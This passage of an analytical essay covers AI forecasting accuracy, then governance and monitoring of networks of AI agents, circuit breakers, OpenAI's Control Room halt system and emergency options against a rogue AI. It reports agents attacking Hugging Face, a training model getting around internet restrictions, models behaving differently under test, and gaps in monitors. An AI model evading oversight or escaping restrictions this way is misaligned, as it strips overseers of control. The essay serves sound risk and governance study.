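Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, but they underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test, which was 82% rather than the 62% they expected.

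Participants did worse at predicting AI's effects outside tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so the results give little reason to favor either view.

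*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is often cited to show that experts know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive. It collected 95 predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. The most common prediction, no matter when people made it, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The study also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

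That second finding was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that the data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or another kind of reasoning, so several people, including I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. They agreed that this was an error. In a corrected count, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The study still shows how long people have been expecting AI within a generation, but it doesn't show that expertise is worthless.

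### A model's form can decide its answer

A computer model's equations may determine its answer before any data go in, even though a model looks more objective than a guess. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist, gives an example. It examines the part of the AI 2027 model that projected how long a task AI could complete. In one version, this length started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

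If T is the time the first doubling takes and a is the share by which each doubling time shrinks, n doublings take

t = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a.

As n grows, t approaches T/a, which is 45 months here, and after that the projected task length is infinite. Going from 15 minutes to about 1,000 hours takes 12 doublings, or 32 months. If AI had started out almost useless and needed 48 doublings, it would still have taken less than 45 months, only about a year longer. With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, the extra 36 doublings would add more than 13 years. The date therefore depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, for which little justification was given, and hardly at all on what AI could do in 2025.

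The full model mixed this curve with slower ones. When a Reddit user reran it with a starting task length of 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. In another test, titotal fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points almost equally well, but by 2030 one projected tasks a few months long and the other infinitely long ones.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. They paid titotal and another critic $500 each for finding errors. Although nothing had changed in the world, the corrections together moved the median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the forecast from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

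But they defended a curve that speeds up. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no longest task, so at some point the measure has to grow faster than any steady doubling. They also argued that the alternative to a flawed model is usually intuition alone, which is worse. Both points are reasonable, but the first suggests only that growth will speed up eventually, and a forecast for 2029 depends on when and by how much. As METR (2026) noted in January, the group's next model was also highly sensitive to this, and there was little data to settle it. In August the group began to rely more on estimates of how much AI helps programmers, which reduces the problem but introduces a reliance on staff surveys.

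Nobody has measured how the collective ability of networks of separately owned agents changes from year to year, so any model of that change would rest almost entirely on assumptions.

### Tests that may not track real ability

Most forecasts use test scores to measure progress, but tests quickly lose their usefulness. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on a new exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the human experts' 90%, and after that the exam's scores barely distinguished the best models. A model can also score well because it has already seen the questions. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option on this exam 57% of the time.

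METR's measure of task length avoids some of these problems, but its tasks are unusually tidy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the 0-to-16 messiness scale METR's researchers used. Their longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require them to work together, as METR acknowledges. That omission matters especially for a networked superintelligence, whose ability would have to come from agents working together.

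### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

AI companies hold nearly all of the best evidence about automated research, which consists of internal productivity figures, records of code changes and the results of unreleased models. Anthropic redacted much of what METR considered most informative. Even forecasters with good contacts rely on information that readers cannot check. For example, Kokotajlo's August estimate of how much AI helped programmers drew on a survey of Anthropic's staff and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt.

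Secrecy can also make forecasts slower to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* warns that if Anthropic doesn't release its most powerful systems, the public may not be able to tell promptly whether the prediction came true.

The networked route poses a different problem because no company holds all the evidence. A bank may know what its own agents do, and a cloud provider may see how much computing power they use, but neither can see what thousands of firms' agents accomplish together. Even someone with access to every file at Anthropic could know little about these combined effects.

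### Forecasters who read each other

When ten forecasters give similar dates, it matters whether they reached them separately. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, then n equally good forecasters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.6, ten forecasters are worth about 1.6, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7.

The real correlation is unknown, but AI forecasters clearly draw on many of the same sources. They read the same METR reports and use the same companies' surveys. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when estimating how quickly AI's help to programmers was growing. The April update gave some weight to company researchers who expected automation soon, and some of those researchers have probably read the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues think the move towards earlier dates is stronger evidence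 because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. They are partly right, but the three are not independent enough to count as three separate findings.

Shared sources can spread mistakes as well as opinions. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues repeated the claim that experts' predictions are indistinguishable from other people's, ten years after Grace published a correction.

Averaging forecasts still helps when people make different mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But taking the median couldn't correct the errors on the AI questions, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

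### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast about AI, unlike one about the weather, can affect what happens. Predicting an early date may attract investors and engineers, who then bring that date closer. Something similar happened with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chip makers adopted it as a plan, and Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

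A forecast of an unplanned, networked superintelligence can affect whether one appears. If the forecast persuaded companies to limit how their agents connect, and no superintelligence appeared, it would look wrong even though it had been useful. It might also give somebody the idea of building such a network on purpose, in which case the result would be planned.

One solution is to make forecasts conditional, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes no deliberate slowdown. This separates technical questions from political ones, but if governments or companies do slow down, it may never be possible to score the forecasts, including the group's dates for 2027.

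### A target without a clear moment of arrival

Some researchers think AGI is not a single threshold, because an AI can be an expert programmer and still fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% are. Small changes in a definition can also shift the forecast date by decades. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of work it was 2116.

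An unplanned network would be even harder to recognise than a single system, and for a rare event even careful judges would often be wrong. Suppose the true chance of a networked superintelligence by the end of 2029 is 1%. A panel would recognise a real one 90% of the time, but would also mistakenly announce one in 2% of the futures without one. The chance of an announcement is then

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 2.9%,

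and fewer than a third of the announcements would be correct. Someone who forecasts the panel's decision should therefore give a number almost three times as high as someone who forecasts the event itself.

### Why the forecasts still deserve weight

A three-year forecast leaves less room for surprises than a forecast for 2060, because the companies, the main methods and many of the data centres that will matter in 2028 already exist or are under construction. One-year forecasts of test scores have also been fairly good, and extending simple trends has been hard to beat. These are strong reasons to expect AI systems to keep improving quickly, but weaker reasons to trust any particular date. A single report moved the forecasts by a year or more, and a lot can change in three years when progress speeds up.

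The many revisions are not a fault in themselves. Good forecasters change their minds when evidence arrives, and someone who still gave the same date as in 2020 would deserve less trust. There is even a rough test for whether a forecaster changes too much. If people start with a probability p and update correctly, the squares of all their changes, including the final one to 0 or 1, should on average add up to

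p(1 − p).

If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates rationally, the squared changes in their probability should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question is resolved. For a forecaster who moves from 50% to 20%, then to 60%, back to 20% and again to 60%, they already add up to 0.57. That suggests overreaction, though one case can't prove it. Applying this test to the AI Futures Project would require tracking its probability for a single fixed event, and it has changed its main milestone more than once.

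Its errors have also gone in both directions. The dates were too early given the evidence from 2025 and, if METR is right, too late given the evidence from 2026. In August Lifland and Halstead both set their forecasts later than the model's to allow for mistakes they hadn't thought of, but the next big surprise favored earlier dates. No simple correction, such as adding two years to every date, would have worked throughout.

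The most important reply is that doubting a forecast is not a reason to think AGI is unlikely to come soon. Someone who rejects every model of AGI still has to decide whether to begin a long and expensive law degree, and ignoring AGI in that decision amounts to assuming that it is far away. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* makes this point and adds that nobody should be confident that AGI *won't* come soon.

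The point applies even more strongly to very small numbers. Suppose a careful argument puts the chance of a sudden networked superintelligence at 0.02%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and in that case the chance would be 2%. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 2% ≈ 0.22%,

about eleven times the original figure. A person who says 0.02% and means it has to be extremely sure of the reasoning, and no evidence about networks of agents is good enough for that. But the same doubt reduces very high estimates, since an argument for 50% could be wrong too.

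### Reporting a range of probabilities

A single figure such as 0.84% looks like a measurement. A range can better show how much is known, and it should cover the probabilities that a well-informed person could defend with the present evidence. Someone might estimate a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 30% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by some date. Their range might be 25% to 35% for rain but 5% to 70% for the AI researcher, because new evidence could easily move the AI estimate a long way.

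A range for a chain of conditions can easily be too wide. The illustrative range for the networked route, 0.02% to 11.7%, assumes that a forecaster who is too low on one of the four numbers is too low on all of them. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out.

1. From its lowest to its highest value, each of the four numbers grows by a factor of 6.5, 6, 5 or 3.
2. The natural logarithms of these factors are about 1.87, 1.79, 1.61 and 1.10.
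3. For independent errors, the widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 3.24. This corresponds to a factor of about 26.
4. The middle of the range, on a scale of ratios, is the square root of 0.02% × 11.7%, or about 0.48%. Dividing and multiplying this by the square root of 26 gives a range of roughly 0.1% to 2.5%.

The calculation treats each pair of values as an equally cautious range, and its inputs are still made up. A mistake that affected several inputs at once would widen the result. For example, someone who underestimates how well agents cooperate would probably set both the chance of a group route and the chance of an unplanned group too low.

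A range can be too wide to ever be wrong, such as "between 0% and 100%", so a forecaster should say what evidence would change each end. The lower end should rise if an experiment showed a group of separately owned agents outperforming its best member across many fields without anyone organising it. The upper end should fall if agents became far more capable and more closely connected over the next year, but the groups they formed by themselves still did only narrow work.

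## Rules and monitoring for networks of agents

Some precautions make sense whether the chance of a networked superintelligence is 0.1% or 2.5%, because groups of agents can do damage long before they are superintelligent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers such dangers. Tomašev and colleagues cite it for two of them, collusion and failure to coordinate. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high together without exchanging messages. Coordination might fail if two agents each assume the other has warned a hospital about a recalled drug.

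Making every agent safe would not remove these dangers. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) gives the example of 100 fishing boats leaving a harbour. A radio message warns of whales, and 90 boats turn back. The other 10 carry on and come home with the only catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Bariach and Law call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if aligning each agent (making it behave in line with human values) does not make their joint behaviour predictable. They argue that aligned agents do not necessarily form an aligned group, and that any open network will also contain agents with other values or none.

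*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to road safety. Driver training improves individual drivers, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras shape how drivers interact. The paper uses the term "agent infrastructure" for shared systems that shape how agents interact.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the market in which agents deal with each other, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They expect every layer to fail sometimes and hope the layers will fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer stops 80% of dangerous groups, independently of the others. Only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, get past all four. But if there is also a 5% chance that one shared flaw, such as a corrupted register of identities, disables every layer at once, the figure rises to

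0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 5.2%.

### A market with gates

In the first layer, agents would trade and cooperate inside a controlled market, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They would get outside information through approved gateways. A person would check their payments, programs and messages before these affected anything outside the market.

A completely sealed market would be almost useless, however, because its agents couldn't pay outside suppliers or write to customers. Any channel that lets them do so could also let harm spread beyond the market. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and do not claim to have solved it. They suggest a market with a limited number of monitored connections to the outside, and want developers to try several designs on narrow, controllable jobs first. For example, a city might let agents arrange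 street light repairs long before it let them run the water supply.

In 2026, most agents work on the ordinary internet. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) repeats a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that, on the present course, an economy of agents will emerge by accident and spill over into the human economy.

### Identities and records

Every agent in the market would have an unforgeable identifier, and a central directory would link it to the legal identity of the agent's owner. When an agent created other agents, the directory would link them to the same owner. If 500 apparently unrelated agents began buying the same chemicals, overseers could quickly find out whether they all had the same owner.

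Ordinary logins are not enough for this. Chan and colleagues explain that a login usually works for only one service, so it can't connect what an agent does at a bank with what it does in an online shop. It also can't connect a helper agent with the agent that created it.

A central directory of this kind threatens privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that a leak could show attackers which agents are worth targeting. But a trusted intermediary could keep each agent owner's name private and release it only when, say, a court needed it, much as a car's number plate can be traced to its owner only through a registry.

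*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without universal registration. Investigators place distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text. In tests with real agents, the simplest version worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection. The method protects privacy better than a directory does, but it only helps after someone has noticed a problem, and only if a supplier has records to search.

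Identities are most useful together with a record of who asked whom to do what. Suppose a clinic's agent asks a second agent to arrange appointments, the second hires a third to sort the patient list, and the third publishes the list by mistake. With a complete record, an investigator could follow the requests back to the decision that caused the leak. Tomašev and colleagues would keep these records in a ledger that nobody can change unnoticed. If eᵢ is the latest entry and H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, the ledger stores

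hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry would change every later fingerprint. But the ledger can't stop an agent from making a false entry. It could also contain business secrets, so the owners would need to agree on who may read it.

Identity is the most advanced part of the proposal in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, finds the strongest convergence on identity and reports that developers increasingly give agents their own credentials. In October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they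 call for every agent to be traceable to whoever launched it, to have only minimal and temporary access, and to leave a record of its actions that it can't alter.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. The Singapore Consensus also notes that some popular agents ignore even the simple files websites use to state what automated visitors may do.

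### Keeping safer agents in business

Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose customers to cheaper ones. Suppose a careful agent charges $1.20 for a job and a careless one charges $1.00. The careless agent causes $1,000 of damage once in 2,000 jobs, an average of 50 cents per job. The careful one does so once in 20,000 jobs, an average of 5 cents per job. If strangers bear the damage, customers will choose the careless agent. If each agent's owner has to pay for it, the careless agent would need to charge $1.50 to cover the damage, and the careful agent $1.25.

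Tomašev and colleagues want the market to charge agents for harm they cause to others. They would also require an agent to deposit money before a high-stakes job and forfeit it if an independent overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. But nobody can reliably estimate the risk of a complicated job in advance, so some of these charges would be guesses.

They also propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. But certificates have failed before. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. A certificate for agents would therefore need someone to check that the certifiers carry out their inspections properly.

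Chan and colleagues also propose giving agents ways to make binding promises, for example by having a third party hold the payment until both sides have delivered. This could prevent many coordination failures, but it would also help agents with different owners work as a team, which a networked superintelligence would have to do. Chan and colleagues note that better cooperation among agents could come at the expense of people outside the group.

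### Dividing the network

A market could also limit traffic between its parts. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of putting agents that run code and agents with access to data in separate areas. An agent in one area could call an agent in the other only through a slower, monitored gateway.

A market with 10,000 agents has nearly 50 million possible pairs of agents. If the operator divides the agents into ten areas of 1,000, about 5 million of those pairs are within an area and 45 million are between areas. With one gateway for each pair of areas, overseers could watch all the traffic between areas at 45 points.

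The drawback is that it would be harder for agents with different skills to work together, and combining skills is the main reason to have a network. It would make sense to put the strictest gateways between areas that are dangerous in combination, such as biological design and the ordering of laboratory supplies, and to leave travel booking and restaurant reservations in the same area.

### From a spike to a pause

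Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" for agents, similar to those that pause trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. The breakers would react to warning signs such as a rapid rise in requests between agents, a group taking over an unusual share of the computing power, or a burst of newly invented tools. The response would start small and grow only if necessary.

In a hypothetical market, agents book freight for 3,000 companies and normally send each other 40,000 requests an hour. At two o'clock one morning, the rate reaches 400,000, and most of the increase comes from 60 agents.

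1. Software notices the spike within seconds, raises the charge for each request and limits how many the 60 agents can send. Nobody approves this at the time, because the market's operator set the limits in advance and a regulator accepted them.
2. Ten minutes later the rate is still high, and some of the 60 agents have begun to create new agents. The software closes the gateway between the freight market and the area where agents run code, and calls the human overseer on duty. The overseer can reopen the gateway or keep it closed.
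3. The overseer traces the requests through the records. If a port has closed and every company is rebooking its cargo, the overseer lifts the limits. If the agents are giving each other work that no owner requested, the overseer isolates them and contacts the owners, who have to explain what their agents were meant to do.
4. If similar activity appears in other markets, an independent supervisory body decides whether to pause all non-essential activity. Deliveries to hospitals continue.
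5. The supervisory body allows a restart once investigators have identified the cause and, if necessary, contained it.

The charge in the first step can be tiny. At a hundredth of a cent per request, an agent that sends 50 requests a day pays half a cent, while one that sends ten million pays $1,000.

Chan and colleagues propose separate "agent channels" for online services, which would make such pauses less disruptive. A bank could close its agent channel while customers continued to log in. Chan and colleagues also want ways to undo what agents have done, such as reversing a batch of mistaken payments. Undoing actions would not help with physical damage, and owners might supervise their agents less carefully if they could always reverse mistakes.

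Online services already limit how many requests a customer can send, but a circuit breaker for a whole network would need many services to share data and agree on who may stop what. It also wouldn't be triggered by a group of agents that became more capable gradually over a year, without a spike in activity.

### Minimum standards for each agent

The second layer resembles ordinary AI safety, except that the agents deal with strangers' agents as well as their own users. Before entering the market, an agent would have to pass tests showing that it resists manipulation, follows its instructions, works within its own restricted environment and leaves records an auditor can read. It would have to pass again whenever the tests improved.

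Authorised overseers would also need to be able to stop an agent. This is harder in a network, because the agent may already have passed parts of its work to twenty others. A market would therefore have to track all delegated work, so that stopping a job also stopped its parts. Tomašev and colleagues add a procedure for restarting safely if the interruption proves unnecessary.

Parts of this layer exist in 2026. AI companies test their models, and businesses often restrict what an agent can access. But the Singapore Consensus describes the leading models as persistently vulnerable to manipulation, and cites a 2025 study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial models. A market that admitted only agents proven to resist manipulation might have very few members.

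Agents can also stay outside the market. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no company can enforce safeguards or watch what it does. The Singapore Consensus puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so controlling only the newest models would not help for long. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts that some agents will eventually have no human owner and will pay for their own computing power.

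Registered agents could refuse to deal with unregistered ones, much as web browsers warn users about insecure sites. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents and people who meet a privately run agent could report harmful behaviour, giving overseers some information about agents that nobody monitors directly. Large groups of agents also need a lot of computing power, and the companies that rent it out can see who their customers are. These measures would make it harder, but not impossible, to run a large group outside the market, and they would protect the market's members more than outsiders.

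### Watching the whole network

The third layer is needed because no set of rules can anticipate everything a group of agents might do. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the authority to monitor the market, investigate incidents and intervene. These bodies would also test both single agents and whole groups for weaknesses, and would have tools to reconstruct how an accident happened.

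People can't review all of this activity. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) thinks human supervision works for perhaps fewer than ten agents, and would outlaw large swarms. By a rough calculation, if a million agents each send 20 requests an hour and each request takes one minute to review, reviewing everything would take more than 330,000 people working at once. If software could pick out the one request in 10,000 that mattered, 34 people would be enough.

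Human review may therefore be feasible if the software chooses well what people should review, but it is very uncertain that it will. Chan and colleagues warn that people ignore alerts when there are too many and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. Other AI systems could review more of the activity, but good reviewers are expensive to run, and cheap ones may miss problems. Tomašev and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how safely weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones.

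Monitoring would also look for dense, lasting clusters of agents that might be turning into a single capable system. If k agents have m pairs in regular contact, the density of the cluster is

2m / (k(k − 1)).

A cluster of 50 agents has 1,225 possible pairs. If 980 of these pairs are in regular contact, the cluster's density is 0.8. A network of a million agents with 20 regular contacts each has an overall density of about 0.00002, so the cluster would stand out.

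A dense cluster of agents may do only routine work, so Tomašev and colleagues would also check for sudden improvements in its ability to solve problems, especially while it is gathering resources and coordinating more closely. Overseers could then investigate only the clusters that met all three conditions.

Current methods for finding clusters mostly come from research on human social networks, but agents differ from people. An owner can delete an agent, copy it or restart it under a new name, so the same group may persist even after all its members have changed. Overseers would therefore have to follow owners and chains of delegated work as well as individual agents. They would also keep some warning thresholds secret, as financial auditors do, so that agents could not adapt to them.

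The closest proposal for the present concerns propaganda. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) calls for "swarm detectors" that look for coordination among accounts, and for an international observatory to track influence campaigns, according to ScienceBlog's *The Rise of the AI Swarms*. Such a detector could find accounts that spread the same story, but it would not measure whether the agents running them could design a drug together.

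In 2026, monitoring takes place mostly inside individual companies' systems, although the Singapore Consensus reports that common standards for recording agents' activity are emerging. It also points out that some of the most consequential uses of AI happen inside AI companies, where outsiders can't see them, and suggests secure ways for authorities to learn more about these uses. Monitoring only public markets would miss the agents most likely to speed up AI research.

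### Outside regulation

The fourth layer gives the others legal force. Its hardest problem is liability, because courts usually look for one actor, one action and one harm. If 1,000 agents with 100 different owners each contribute a little to a market crash, it may be impossible to say which owner caused it. Mint's *Agentic AI can run amok* argues that courts will at least need records of who deployed which agents.

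Corporate law offers a partial model, since a court can hold a company responsible without deciding which employee was at fault. The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed in *Q&A*, argues that groups such as companies and states are best understood as agents with their own goals. But a newly formed group of AI agents, unlike a company, has no name, address or bank account. Compulsory insurance might work better, because an insurer could pay the victims first, charge the owners of risky agents more, and refuse to cover agents that lacked basic controls.

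Existing rules mostly concern individual AI systems. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* notes that the European Union's AI Act focuses its rules for the most advanced models on testing each model and reducing its risks. The article compares this to bank regulation before the financial crisis, which examined individual banks and paid too little attention to the system that connected them.

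In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The initiative addresses how agents interact, but Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts voluntary guidelines rather than binding rules. Voluntary standards may still spread if large customers insist on them, but the agent owners who cause the most trouble are the least likely to adopt them.

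Binding rules would bring a different danger, because whoever runs the directory of agents could shut out a business by cancelling its agents' identities, and whoever controls the circuit breakers could stop a competitor's work. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or a highly capable group of agents, might take over these systems and use them for their own purposes. They also propose extra scrutiny of any owner or group that gathers an outsized share of computing power.

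Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is that a few large platforms each control their own agents tightly and nobody can settle disputes between them. Baronchelli's alternative is to divide the powers among institutions, as financial markets do. For example, one body might issue identities, another might monitor the market, and courts might hear appeals. This would make capture harder but slow down decisions, so the institutions would have to agree in advance on who could order an immediate pause. Agents also cross borders easily, and a country with weak rules could attract owners excluded by other countries.

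### Whether a network is easier to govern

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. Nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its decisions, but overseers can see which agents contact each other, charge them for doing so, and cut off some while the rest continue. On this view, governing a network means setting rules for a market, which is more familiar than the hard problem of understanding how a model works inside.

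The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the market already has identities, records and gateways. Without these, overseers can see very little. Even with them, every agent contains a model that nobody fully understands, and overseers can see messages without understanding them. The investigators of the July 2026 incident had most of the agents' messages but could not tell how much of the coordination was useful.

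A single system has an advantage too, because its developer can usually turn it off. Hyperdimensional makes this point about the July agents, which still ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A network with thousands of owners in dozens of countries has no single off switch unless somebody builds one, and people would be tempted to seize control of a switch that powerful.

The claim is therefore most convincing for networks with a single operator, such as a large company's internal agents, and least convincing for agents that meet on the open internet. But even a single operator has to act in time, and OpenAI's agents had days to organise in July.

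## Emergency plans, slowing development, and how much to spend on an uncertain risk

Rules for networks of agents will sometimes fail, so companies and governments also need emergency plans. They could also slow AI development to gain time to prepare. Both options cost money and delay useful work, and the illustrative probability estimates for a sudden networked superintelligence differ by a factor of several hundred. We can still identify which precautions are worth taking at almost any of those estimates.

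### What an emergency response needs

Governments already plan for events whose timing they can't predict, such as pandemics and terrorist attacks. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) applies methods from this kind of planning to AI, and one of its scenarios is a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, uses this term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. This definition does not require the AI to be superintelligent.

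Somebody has to notice a problem before an emergency plan can be used. In July 2026, at least a week passed after OpenAI's agents first misbehaved before the company discovered that they had attacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which warning signs matter most. Developers rely heavily on pre-release tests, but a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

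Somebody also needs the authority to act. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a cloud provider all notice strange traffic between agents. Each can switch off its own agents, but perhaps nobody can order a fourth company to do the same. Somani and colleagues report that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has which powers.

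The right response to an attack also depends on who or what is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by AI agents. A hostile government might respond to threats or negotiation, but agents that nobody controls probably would not, and mistaking one for the other could start a war.

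Emergency preparation also requires ways to stop the computing involved, contacts in other countries, and a plan for recovery. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have concentrated on prevention and written very little about what to do once an AI is outside human control. Gruetzemacher separates the response, which means containing the AI and ending the threat, from resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions to reduce the damage. For example, a hospital that practises working from paper records can keep treating patients while its AI agents are off. It also needs clean copies of its software, because restoring an infected copy could restart the problem.

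### How OpenAI stops its own agents

OpenAI has had to test several of these elements in practice. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded at the same time. Software inspects a model's activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

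In a second incident, in September, these arrangements detected a problem but failed to stop it quickly. A model in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

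In November OpenAI announced a central halt system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works.

1. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identifier. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the software that runs the model. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
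3. If a monitor or a person orders a stop, Control Room refuses every later request from that job. This takes at most 35 seconds.
4. If Control Room itself breaks down, no job gets any output until it is working again.

The system does not depend on the researcher's own code, which changes often and may be faulty. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitor decides to stop the job. A faster switch would have made little difference in September while staff were still unsure whether to use it. OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

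OpenAI also tries to find gaps before its agents do. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet and to contact agents they should be isolated from. This directly tests whether another unplanned group could form.

### When the agents have many owners

Control Room can stop a job because all of OpenAI's research passes through a few pieces of software that the company controls. Agents that belong to thousands of businesses have no such shared point of control. Suppose they run on computers from 40 cloud providers, and each provider has a 90% chance of stopping its share within an hour of a request. On average 36 providers would succeed, but there is only about a 1.5% chance that all 40 would. If the remaining tenth of the network could double every day, it would return to full size in a little over three days.

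*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a hostile AI had spread around the world. The options are drastic because the paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

The most destructive option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics, since at full strength it would produce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a metal building without windows reduces the field tenfold, and nobody can find out how well real data centres would withstand a pulse without setting one off. Each explosion strongly affects only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land. They could also wreck power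 grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would be hard to do completely. The government could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. It could also target the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the system's 13 root servers. Even if all the servers went down, stored copies of the addresses would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting 10 to 20 major exchange points and some key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some of it.

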